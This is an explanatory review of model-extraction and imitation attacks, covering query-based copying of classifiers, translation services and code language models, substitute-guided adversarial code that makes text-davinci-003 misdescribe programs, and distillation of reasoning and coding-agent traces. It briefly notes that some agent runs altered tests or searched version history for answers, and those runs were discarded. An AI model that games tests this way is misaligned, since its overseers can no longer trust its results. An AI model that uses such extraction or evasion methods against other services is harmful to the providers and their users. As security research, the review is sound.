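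The copies also resembled their targets in wording. They scored 66 to 69 BLEU when compared with the target's translations instead of human ones. In a separate German-to-English test, two models trained on the same data with different random starts scored only 62 against each other. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for an English–German copy could cost as little as $10.

### Generating inputs with no data at all

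An attacker with no suitable inputs can train a second network, a generator, to produce them. The attacker rewards the generator for images on which the substitute's and the target's outputs differ, then trains the substitute on the target's outputs for those images. As the substitute improves, the generator has to produce new images on which the outputs differ.

Shafran and colleagues ran one such attack, DFME (data-free model extraction), against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The generated images worked far better than random ones, but the attack used 20 million queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that data-free attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Orekondy and colleagues' method.

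Twenty million queries would cost $20,000 to $200,000 at the $1 to $10 per 1,000 image queries that De Cristofaro gives as typical. Shafran and colleagues estimate that having people label all of CIFAR-10 would cost about $2,400. The queries would cost less than the labeling only if the attacker paid less than $0.00012 for each one.

They also argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat from model extraction in general. In their experiments, the attacker's success depended mainly on having data like the target's training data. A CIFAR-10 copy trained on 10% of the target's training images and no others reached 79.2% accuracy, against 95.5% for the target. With half of the training images, it reached 92.1%. Adding other images improved the copy by up to 50% when the attacker held only 1% of the training data, but by no more than 1.4% when they held half. The substitute learned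 as well and as quickly from the data set's correct labels as from the target's answers. An attacker who already has the right images may therefore gain only labels from the target.

To test why unrelated inputs help, Shafran and colleagues altered their target models to give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. The extra queries then helped little or did harm, although the effect was weaker for some of the text queries. How well unrelated photographs work therefore depends on whether the target behaves consistently on inputs outside its subject.

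Other experiments show that the argument does not hold for every target. Jagielski and colleagues used a target trained on a billion private photographs. Substitutes trained on its answers for a tenth of ImageNet did better than those trained on the public labels for the same images, by 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points depending on the substitute. Wallace and colleagues found that a translation model learned faster from another model's output than from human translations, probably because the machine's sentences are simpler. A target that has seen much more data than the attacker, or whose outputs would take an expert to write, is therefore more useful to the attacker than a cheap labelling service. Shafran and colleagues themselves make an exception for medical data.

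### Does it pay to choose queries carefully?

Active learning, an established field of machine learning, studies how to choose which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that a model thief is an active learner with unusual freedom to choose inputs. A human annotator would struggle to label an invented, meaningless input, but a prediction API returns an output for any input.

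Suppose, for example, that a model answers "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. Finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random queries, but only ten with binary search, because each answer halves the remaining range. In general, the number of random queries grows with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, while the number of chosen queries grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

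Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended this to linear classifiers with many inputs. Each query shrinks the set of models consistent with the answers so far. For a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 900 labels were enough to recover the direction of the weights to within 0.0001, for $0.09 on Amazon. For kernel support vector machines, whose boundaries can be curved, their method needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than the one Tramèr and colleagues used in 2016.

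Choosing queries adaptively has brought smaller and less reliable gains for deep networks. Orekondy and colleagues let their attacker learn which kinds of photograph were most useful. When the pool included the bird classifier's own training images, the attacker needed 10,000 queries to match what random choice achieved with 60,000. With unrelated photographs, the improvement was marginal in most cases. Querying the images on which the target was least certain, a standard rule in active learning, worked worse than querying those on which it was confident. An uncertain answer often meant that the image was unrelated to the task. Krishna and colleagues had little success in adapting active learning to text, where words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts.

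Jagielski and colleagues found another way to reduce the number of queries, which was to also train on images they never sent to the target. They used MixMatch, a method in which the substitute predicts labels for these images and is trained on those predictions along with the target's answers. The attacker held all the target's training images but none of the labels, which is a generous assumption. The table gives the resulting agreement with two targets, one for CIFAR-10 and one for photographs of house numbers.

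| Queries | CIFAR-10, answers only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | House numbers, answers only | House numbers, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 97.6% |

Returns from additional queries diminish steeply. Without MixMatch, the first 750 additional queries reduced disagreement on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 26%, and the next 3,000 reduced it to 13%, so halving disagreement took about four times as many queries. At that rate, 99% agreement would take well over half a million queries, while the training set has only 50,000 images. With MixMatch, agreement on house numbers had almost stopped rising by 1,000 queries.

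Task accuracy also levels off. In Krishna and colleagues' test of whether one sentence follows from another, the copy trained on Wikipedia text scored 77.8% with as many queries as the target had training examples, and 79.3% with ten times as many. The target scored 85.8%.

### Why an accurate copy may not be a faithful one

A substitute can become accurate by learning the task, which is the same for every good model. To be faithful, it must also learn the target's mistakes, many of which depend on chance details of the target's training. The target's answers contain some of these mistakes, but training favours patterns that hold across many examples, so the substitute can easily miss an isolated error. In most cases, Krishna and colleagues' copies agreed with their targets only slightly more often than they gave the right answer. Agreement was even lower on nonsense queries. Their question-answering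 copy scored 79 on real questions, but on random words its answers overlapped with the target's by only about 51 points, even though it had trained on such queries.

Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement between a copy and its target comes from chance. A network starts training from random weights and sees the training examples in random order, so its final weights vary from run to run. The target in their experiment classified clothing photographs with about 90% accuracy, and the attacker was given its exact training data and method. Copies trained with different starting weights and a different order agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images. Reusing the target's starting weights and order raised agreement only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from the graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

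The copies matched less well on inputs other than ordinary images. Even with the same starting weights and order, agreement was 73.6% on adversarial examples and 65.7% on random pixels. With different starting weights and order, it was 67.1% and 60.2%. Some adversarial attacks practised on a substitute will therefore not carry over to the original model.

The figure of about 93% is specific to that classifier, since the house-number copies reached 97.6%. Images typical of their class were the easiest to match, so the limit is probably higher on easier tasks. In theory, the number of examples needed to copy a deep network with random weights faithfully grows exponentially with depth, for a broad family of learning methods that includes ordinary gradient descent. But trained networks do not have random weights, so the clothing experiment is more direct evidence about them.

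In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much predictions can vary among copies with high fidelity scores. They copied networks that predicted income, employment and house moves from census records, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its neurons. With Orekondy and colleagues' attack, fidelity stayed above 91%, but between 20% and 100% of the people in the data received a different prediction from at least one variant.

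That range counts a person even if only one of the 5,000 variants gave them a different prediction, so it can make the disagreement look worse than it is. A steadier measure is the share of people whose prediction changed between the original copy and any single variant. For income, with at most 3% of neurons switched off, the worst variant changed the prediction for 8% to 10% of people. For house moves, the figure was close to zero, even though at least 40% of people got a different prediction from at least one variant. Baltz and colleagues made their variants from only one theft per data set, so they did not directly measure how much independently stolen copies would differ. Their results still matter to a buyer of stolen predictions, because two copies with nearly the same fidelity can treat the same loan applicant differently.

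### What carries over to current services

The basic methods have changed little. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still divides attacks that copy a model's behaviour into those that use existing data and those that generate new data. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) still identifies API queries as the main route for attacking cloud services, whereas devices in customers' hands can also be attacked physically. Baltz and colleagues' experiments in 2026 used an attack that Orekondy and colleagues published in 2018.

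The budgets and scores from these experiments are harder to apply to current language models. The classifiers had a fixed list of answers, and a few hundred dollars bought a fair sample of their behavior. A current language model accepts almost any request, and if its provider withholds log probabilities, the attacker sees only text. Wallace and colleagues' translation attack is the closest older experiment because it also worked from text alone, but translation between two languages is one narrow skill. The prompts an attacker chooses for a general model also determine which of its skills the substitute learns.

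## How well did a small model copy the coding skills of a large one?

Li and colleagues chose prompts for three coding skills, collected a large model's answers and trained much smaller models on them, one skill at a time. They describe this as the first imitation attack on large language models for code. The best copies scored 10% below the large model at writing programs, 4% above it at translating them and 37% above it at summarising them. These scores measure how closely an output resembles a reference answer, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better program or summary.

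### Targets, substitutes and data

The main target was text-davinci-003, a general-purpose OpenAI model that Li and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters. They also attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much per token. The substitutes were CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, and CodeBERT, with 125 million, so the main target was about 800 times the size of the larger substitute. Both substitutes had already been trained on large collections of public code, so they only had to learn the task from the target's answers, as with Krishna and colleagues' copies of BERT models.

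Each task had a proxy dataset, which supplied the queries, and a reference dataset, which supplied the test.

| Task | Input and output | Queries | Proxy dataset | Reference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | English request to Python | 2,000 | XLCoST (but see below) | CoNaLa |
| Translation | Java to C# | 10,000 | XLCoST | CodeXGLUE |
| Summarisation | function to one sentence | 8,000 | DualCODE | CodeSearchNet |

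The source of the synthesis queries is unclear. The paper's table of datasets lists XLCoST as the proxy and CoNaLa as the reference, but its text names CoNaLa as the proxy. CoNaLa is a collection of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow with short Python solutions. If the queries and the test both came from CoNaLa, the attacker had inputs just like those in the test, and Shafran and colleagues found that such inputs make copying much easier. The 500 test items match the size of CoNaLa's standard test set, but CoNaLa also has 2,379 training examples, enough to supply the 2,000 queries, so the sizes don't show where the queries came from.

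### How the outputs were scored

Li and colleagues scored summaries with BLEU, the measure that Wallace and colleagues used for translations. BLEU is based on the share of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference.

For code they used CodeBLEU, which averages four comparisons with a reference program:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = 0.25\,B + 0.25\,B_w + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,D$$

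$B$ is ordinary BLEU on the program's tokens, and $B_w$ is the same measure with extra weight on the programming language's keywords. $A$ compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest, and $D$ compares data flow, or which variables get their values from which others. None of the four involves running the program. A program that scores 20, 25, 60 and 40 on the four parts has a CodeBLEU of about 36.

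### Three ways to ask

The simplest prompts were zero-shot, with an instruction such as "summarize the following code in one sentence" followed by the code. In-context prompts began with a few worked examples. Li and colleagues chose these from a prepared pool of good examples, using the closest matches to each new item. For chain-of-thought prompts, they made two requests. They first told the model to think step by step, then sent its reasoning back with the question and asked for a final answer.

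The first version of *On the Feasibility of Specialized Ability Stealing for Large Language Code Models* gives the scores of CodeT5 substitutes trained on each kind of answer. The last column shows how many of the target's answers failed an automatic check before training.

| Task | Zero-shot | In-context | Chain of thought | Answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis (CodeBLEU) | 23.39 | 23.67 | 24.79 | 2.4% to 4.6% |
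| Translation (CodeBLEU) | 36.31 | 41.79 | 34.64 | 25% to 29% |
| Summarisation (BLEU) | 11.57 | 18.84 | 13.76 | under 1% |

Examples helped most with summaries and hardly at all with synthesis. Li and colleagues think the added context makes the target's answers more accurate. Examples probably also help by showing the target what form of answer to give, since answers in the expected form get higher similarity scores.

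In the final version, which Li and colleagues published at a software engineering conference in 2024, in-context prompts have a far larger effect on translation, raising the score from 36.31 to 72.19. The examples probably do not account for all of this increase. The zero-shot score is the same in both versions, but the target's own translation score rose from 37.79 in the first version to 69.15 in the final one. Li and colleagues may have changed how they ran or scored part of the test.

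Chain of thought was the best scheme only for synthesis, where it led by about one point. On summarisation it beat zero-shot prompts but did much worse than prompts with worked examples. Two authors read 150 responses for each task and found meaningful reasoning in 7 summarisation responses and 13 synthesis responses. The other summarisation responses gave the final answer as the reasoning, so the attacker paid for a second request and learned little. Newer reasoning models might give a different result.

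### What the queries cost

Every example in a prompt adds tokens, and the attacker pays for them again with each query. The table shows the final version's scores for summarisation with one to five examples. Li and colleagues give no unit for the cost, so the last column compares each cost with that of using one example.

| Examples in the prompt | CodeT5 (BLEU) | CodeBERT (BLEU) | Relative cost |
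|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.20 | 10.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16.51 | 12.90 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 17.05 | 13.95 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 14.09 | 3.81 |
| 5 | 16.96 | 13.88 | 4.74 |

Adding a fourth example raised the cost by 38% and CodeT5's score by 4%, and adding a fifth made both substitutes worse. Li and colleagues recommend three examples, but their main result for summarisation, 17.72, came from using four.

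The target's published price was $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, and it accepted at most 4,097 tokens per query, including the answer, so each query cost at most about $0.08. One query for each of the 20,000 items in the three tasks would have cost at most about $1,640, or a tenth of that on gpt-3.5-turbo. Real prompts were probably much shorter than the limit.

Additional queries also brought diminishing returns. On synthesis, a CodeT5 substitute scored roughly 16.4 with 5% of the queries, or about 100, and 24.84 with the full set. A CodeT5 trained on the proxy dataset's own answers scored 11.53, so the first 100 queries produced more than a third of the total improvement over that baseline.

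The attacker can also choose the target's decoding settings. Li and colleagues tried 25 combinations of temperature and top-p on summarisation, with 50 queries for each, and got the best answers with both set to 0.5. Extreme values gave worse answers, but the settings mattered less than the number of queries or examples.

### Filtering the answers

Before training, Li and colleagues discarded answers that failed a simple check. Summaries had to fall within set length limits, and they also removed out-of-place words in case the provider had planted them as a watermark. They checked code with tree-sitter, a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of source code and reports errors. Tree-sitter can handle fragments that wouldn't run by themselves. They then used Semgrep to search the code for suspicious patterns.

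The parser rejected about a quarter of the translations. The data probably caused most of these failures, because the Java functions had been cut out of larger programs and lacked information needed for the translation. When Li and colleagues ran the same check on the reference dataset's own code, 17% of it failed.

Filtering shortened training by 35% for CodeT5 and 15% for CodeBERT in the one reported test, on summarisation, but it lowered scores by up to 4%.

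A parser check also doesn't show whether a program does what the user asked. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request to join the strings "a", "b" and "c". One model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is valid Python but doesn't join the strings and has a second "b" in place of "c". This answer would pass a parser check and go into the training data.

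The standard method described in *Personalised Distillation* (2023) is stricter. It runs each of the large model's programs on unit tests, which are small checks with known correct results, and keeps only the programs that pass every test. The attacker therefore needs tests for every task, but questions from a site like Stack Overflow don't include them.

### How close the copies came

The table gives the final scores for CodeT5 substitutes of both targets, using the best prompt scheme for each task.

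| Task | text-davinci-003 | Its copy | Change | gpt-3.5-turbo | Its copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis (CodeBLEU) | 27.51 | 24.84 | −10% | 24.11 | 22.85 | −5% |
| Translation (CodeBLEU) | 69.15 | 72.19 | +4% | 65.33 | 67.40 | +3% |
| Summarisation (BLEU) | 12.90 | 17.72 | +37% | 12.20 | 16.51 | +35% |

For an attacker, gpt-3.5-turbo was better value than text-davinci-003, because copies of it scored about 93% as high for a tenth of the price per token.

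The target's answers also made much better training data than the ones the attacker already had. The CodeT5 trained on the proxy dataset's own answers scored less than half as high as the substitute on synthesis. In the first version of the paper, it also scored lower on translation (27.57 against 41.79) and summarisation (11.02 against 18.84). A CodeT5 trained on the reference dataset scored about the same as the substitute on synthesis, so querying the target made up for not having that dataset.

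This differs from Shafran and colleagues' result for image classifiers, where correct labels taught a substitute as well as the target's answers did. Unlike a photograph of a cat, which has one correct label, a programming request has many acceptable solutions, and datasets differ in the style and quality of their solutions. Li and colleagues attribute the substitute's advantage to the variety and quality of the target's answers. When asked to decode a hexadecimal string, the baseline produced a garbled call to a function named `hex_decode`, while the substitute correctly combined two of Python's built-in functions. Some of the baseline's low score may also reflect a mismatch in style between the proxy and reference datasets.

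### Did the copies surpass the original?

Li and colleagues report that their substitutes surpassed text-davinci-003 by 10.33% on average. This is the mean of the three rounded changes in the table: −10%, +4% and +37%. The average is positive only because of the summarisation result; without it, the average is about −3%.

The target scored badly on summaries largely because it wrote long ones, which is also the reason Li and colleagues give. For one function, the reference is "Patch a resource." The target's summary also mentioned checking access, showing the context and using updated data. All of this describes the function, but most of the words are absent from the reference, which lowers the summary's BLEU score. Li and colleagues say it is hard to decide which kind of summary is better. Someone trying to understand the code might well prefer the longer one, though a developer who wants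 a brief label would prefer the short one.

The substitute had trained on answers to prompts with worked examples. In the first version, substitutes trained on zero-shot answers scored 11.57, below the target's 12.90. This suggests that the substitute leads mostly because it learned a shorter style, and gives little reason to think it understands code better than the target.

The differences on the other two tasks are small. When two models' scores on CoNaLa were less than five points apart, Evtikhiev and colleagues could not tell with 95% certainty which model people preferred using any metric they tried, including CodeBLEU. They had 12 developers grade the output of five models from 0 to 4, with an average of 4.5 grades per answer, and made artificial models for further comparisons by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones.

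The target led by 2.67 points on synthesis. If the test used CoNaLa, as the table of datasets indicates, that lead is too small to establish that the target writes better code than its copy. The five-point threshold doesn't directly apply to translation, where the copy led by 3.04 points on longer programs in another language. Evtikhiev and colleagues found a threshold of two points on a dataset of card-game code, so the threshold depends on the data. For summaries, they cite a study by Roy and colleagues, which found differences of less than two points unreliable. The 4.82-point difference on summaries is well above that, but Roy and colleagues also found that BLEU was more likely than the other metrics to show a difference where people saw none.

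*CodeBLEU* (2020), the paper that introduced the measure, found that it tracked human scores more closely than BLEU did, both for generating code from text and for translating code. However, nearly all CoNaLa answers are a single line, which leaves little structure for CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow comparisons. Evtikhiev and colleagues preferred ChrF, a simpler measure that compares sequences of characters. *MATCH* (2025) proposes a learned measure and checks it against human grades from the same CoNaLa study.

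Average similarity scores also don't show how many answers are correct. If every answer from one model scores 50, while half the answers from another score 100 and the other half score 0, both models average 50, but the second solves half the problems and the first may solve none. Evtikhiev and colleagues give a similar example using BLEU, where the incorrect `set(['a','b','b'])` scored 48. Only running the code would show how many of the copies' programs worked.

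The target, text-davinci-003, may also have scored higher because it had already seen some of the answers, since CoNaLa and the other test sets are public. Evtikhiev and colleagues left OpenAI's Codex out of their card-game test because it reproduced the reference answers, evidently from its training data. The target would not have this advantage on an attacker's private code.

### Similar scores without similar answers

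Even a perfect measure of quality would not show how closely the substitutes copied the target. To measure that, Li and colleagues would have had to compare each substitute's output with the target's output for the same prompt, as Wallace and colleagues did for translation services. A substitute and its target could each score 25 against the reference and still produce quite different programs. If the substitute scores higher on summaries because it writes shorter ones than the target, the higher score is a sign of a less faithful copy.

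Later work on a coding agent shows that a student model can succeed at tasks without closely imitating its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared the runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those of a smaller model trained on them. The smaller model's successful runs shared only 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, almost the same as its failed runs (19.3%).

### Using a copy to mislead the target

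Li and colleagues also used a substitute to make adversarial examples for the summarisation task. The aim was to rewrite a program without changing what it does, so that the target would describe it wrongly. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the program through the substitute and use its internal attention scores, which the target's API doesn't provide, to find the tokens that most influence the summary.
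2. Rewrite those tokens in ways meant to preserve the program's behaviour.
3. Send the altered program to the target and see whether the summary is wrong.

In one example, a program tests whether a number is a palindrome. Replacing the variable `x` with `x*x/x` made text-davinci-003 summarise the program incorrectly every time. The change was meant to be harmless, and in ordinary arithmetic the two expressions are equal for every `x` except zero, where `x*x/x` fails.

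They generated up to 90 altered programs with each of four methods. They sent each program to the target three times, because its answers vary, and judged the results by hand. An example was stable if it worked all three times and unstable if it worked only once or twice.

| Method | Meant to preserve behaviour | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | no | 1.11% | 4.44% |
| Radar | yes | 0% | 1.47% |
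| CCTest | yes | 0% | 1.13% |
| Substitute-guided attack | yes | 9.5% | 4.78% |

With at most 90 programs per method, 9.5% is at most eight or nine stable examples. That is still a large difference, because no other method found more than one. CCTest is the most informative comparison because the rewriting rule in the palindrome example comes from it. Without a substitute model, CCTest produced no stable examples, which suggests that knowing where to apply a rule matters more than the rule itself. CodeAttack needs access to a model's internals and often deletes or replaces important tokens. Nearly a third of its altered programs no longer compiled.

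The attacker can also run the search locally on the substitute without paying for queries. Li and colleagues needed seconds to minutes per example, and say that attacks on ordinary text typically take hours. *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (2026) still names the cost of queries and the huge number of possible rewrites as the main obstacles for attackers who cannot see inside a model. Some attacks may not need a copy of the target. Jia, Păsăreanu and their colleagues study whether examples made on smaller code models, which were not trained to imitate the target, also fool large language models.

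### Other coding tasks

The experiments covered only three tasks, all with short inputs. Li and colleagues left out programming-contest problems because the descriptions were too long for the target model. They warn that results could differ considerably for code completion. They also didn't test GPT-4 or Claude 2 as targets, or newer open models such as StarCoder as substitutes. Later academic work on query-only attacks has done little to fill these gaps. In 2024, Yang and colleagues collected 79 papers on attacks against code models, but they base their account of imitation on Li and colleagues' study alone.

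The closest later evidence on vulnerability and clone detection comes from permitted distillation, where the developer of the small model has full access to the large one. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) covers three tasks: finding defective code, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), and predicting which type of error a program should handle. It compares four distillation methods, two teachers and eight student designs, with students of 0.6 million to 124 million parameters. Distillation consistently beat ordinary training on the same tasks. Teachers trained specifically on code worked better than general ones, but giving the student a design similar to the teacher's made no decisive difference.

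That last result is encouraging for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. But the most successful methods train the student to match the teacher's internal features, which no prediction API returns. Methods that match only the teacher's output scores are closer to what an outsider could do, if the service reveals those scores. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) extends permitted distillation to clone detection across programming languages.

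A query-only attack on any of these detection tasks would be easier to evaluate than the attacks on synthesis or translation. The target's output is one of a fixed set of answers, such as "vulnerable" or "safe", so the attacker can count how often the substitute gives the same answer and how often each model is correct. Code completion is harder to evaluate because many continuations of the same file can be correct.

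## What is known about the copying of today's coding models?

Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small model could learn individual coding skills from a large one. Researchers have since trained much stronger substitutes on the reasoning and tool use of open models, and American companies have accused Chinese rivals of doing the same with closed ones. The experiments with open models measure how much the substitutes improve. The accusers have given counts of queries but little information about what those queries added to the rivals' models.

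### What imitators of ChatGPT picked up

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models, training them a little further on ChatGPT's answers. Some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked such claims by training their own imitations on two collections of ChatGPT answers. The broad collection held about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research data set and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The narrow one held 6,000 short factual questions with answers, which ChatGPT had generated from ten examples in Natural Questions, a standard test of facts found in Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion.

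About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better. But on tests with fixed correct answers, training on the broad collection did not improve general knowledge, factual recall or programming, and sometimes made them worse. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

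| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 narrow questions | 22 | 27 |

The narrow questions closed about a third of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and almost two thirds of the larger one's.

Training on broad conversations had mostly taught the imitation models to write in ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. One imitation model answered a technical question with the same layout as ChatGPT, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows, and that developers of open models would gain more from better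 base models than from more imitation data.

The crowd ratings don't cover code because Gudibande and colleagues removed the coding prompts, which the workers couldn't judge reliably. Their finding on programming comes from one automatic test, HumanEval. They also tried only simple ways of collecting data, and they acknowledged that a far larger and more varied dataset might work.

### Distilling code reasoning with permission

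Better base models and much larger collections became available within two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek permits others to train on its output. Researchers call a model whose output is used to train another model the teacher, and the model that learns from it the student.

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) gave 28,904 questions from programming contests and similar sites to R1, most of them many times. They kept 736,712 Python solutions with the reasoning that led to them, and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on the result. They tested the models mainly on LiveCodeBench, using 279 contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025. A solution counts only if it passes the problem's tests when run, so LiveCodeBench measures ability far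 more directly than CodeBLEU does.

| Source of the R1 traces | Number of traces | 7B student | 32B student | 32B student, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.7% | 30.1% | 2.4% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 25.5% | 54.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek's own students | not listed | 38.0% | 58.1% | 28.5% |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 736,712 | 51.3% | 61.8% | 31.5% |

R1 solved 65.6% of all the problems and 37.4% of the hard ones, so the best student came within four points of a much larger teacher. The comparison doesn't include scores for the Qwen models before training. The students trained on 17,000 traces are the closest to a baseline, but those traces and the ones used to train OpenThinker were also used to teach mathematics, so the training sets differ in more than size.

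Scores were still rising when the data ran out. Adding new and harder questions raised them the most, so a copier needs a large supply of good problems as well as a large query budget.

The students' gains also stayed fairly close to what they had practised. Adding 356,000 C++ solutions did not improve Python scores, but it raised the 32B student's total on a set of C++ olympiad problems from 145.5 to 175.5. This agrees with the contrast Gudibande and colleagues found between narrow and broad imitation.

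### Distilling the work of coding agents

Contest problems fit on a page, but a coding agent works on a whole project. A trajectory is the record of one such job, including every action the agent took and its result. The usual test for these agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs in real Python projects. The agent must find and fix each bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests.

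Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA collected 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages from two open Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, for *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026). They discarded runs in which the agent ran out of turns, altered the tests or looked for the answer in the project's version history. *SWE-Lego* (2026) used a smaller set of checked trajectories. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used trajectories from the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, first 300,000 recorded without code execution and then 13,000 recorded with it.

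| Data set | Trajectories | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 18,000 | Qwen3, 8B | – | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego | 18,000 | Qwen3, 32B | – | 52.6% |
| SWE-ZERO and SWE-HERO | 313,000 | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | – | 62.2% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, part | those without written reasoning | Qwen3, 30B | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Open-SWE-Traces, all | 207,489 | Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 50.0% | 60.2% |

The last student reached 61.7% with different agent software, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer. It also improved on two harder tests, from 33.5% to 57.1% on 300 faults in several languages and from 28.4% to 36.8% on the 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro. MiniMax-M2.5, the stronger teacher, scored 80.2% on both SWE-bench Verified and the multilingual test, and 55.4% on Pro. The training therefore closed about half of the gap between student and teacher on the multilingual test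 and about a third on each of the other two.

Ahmad and colleagues compare agents that four teams built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and ran with similar agent software. Three agents from 2025 scored 20.6%, 38.0% and 52.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and SWE-HERO scored 62.2% in 2026. The base model didn't change, so the improvement came from the training added to it, which bears on the claim that the base model matters most. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better trajectories and how much from better ways of using them.

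More trajectories do not always help, either. An agent can repair a fault after dozens of pointless or risky steps, and a student model trained on the whole record learns those steps too. *SWE-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scored successful trajectories for quality and kept the best tenth. Students trained on that tenth outperformed students trained on all of them, with relative gains of up to 24% on SWE-bench Verified and 12% on SWE-bench Pro. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the known correct repair to judge whether each step made progress. With only 1,800 curated tasks, its method beat ordinary training on successful runs by up to 10.8 percentage points.

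The experiments by Gudibande and colleagues differ from the later ones in nearly every way that might matter. Their largest imitation set in 2023 had 150 million tokens, while the teacher models in Open-SWE-Traces generated about 6.8 billion. The later students started from models that could already program well, and they were trained on one kind of work. The 2023 result still holds as a warning about broad imitation with a weak base model and little data, but it is a poor guide to what a well-funded company could get from a current coding model.

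### Why the steps are worth more than the answer

The later students also trained on different material, though with the same kind of loss as the copies of translation services. Suppose the teacher solves problem $x$ with program $a$. If the student sees only the program, its loss is

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\log q(a \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student assigns. If it also sees the teacher's reasoning steps $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, the loss becomes

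$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(r_i \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}) \;-\; \log q(a \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

The second formula breaks the task into smaller steps. Suppose a problem asks for the shortest route through a road network. A student trained on the program alone has to learn to get from the question to the finished code in one step. If the training data includes the reasoning, the student can learn to check that no distance is negative, choose a standard algorithm that works under that condition, confirm that the network is small enough, and then write the code. Each of these steps is easier to learn, and most of them come up again in other problems. A student trained on answers it cannot work out may learn to guess instead, a danger that Gudibande and colleagues also mention.

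An agent's trajectory also includes the result of each action. A repair may be only two lines long, but the trajectories in Open-SWE-Traces average between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the agent software and whether the teacher wrote out its reasoning. Each turn gives the student model the information the teacher had, such as the error message from a failed test, and the action the teacher took next. The trajectory also shows how the teacher recovered from a wrong guess, which the finished repair leaves out.

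A surprising result in *OpenCodeReasoning* supports this account. Ahmad and colleagues ran the programs from 445,618 traces whose questions came with tests, then trained a 14B student on different selections of those traces.

| Traces used | Number | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% |
| Program passes the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% |
| Program fails the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% |

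Students trained on incorrect programs did better than students trained on correct ones. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the incorrect programs coming from harder questions, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning. But if students learned mainly from the final program, training only on incorrect programs should have done real damage. The 32B student also learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones, as R1 does.

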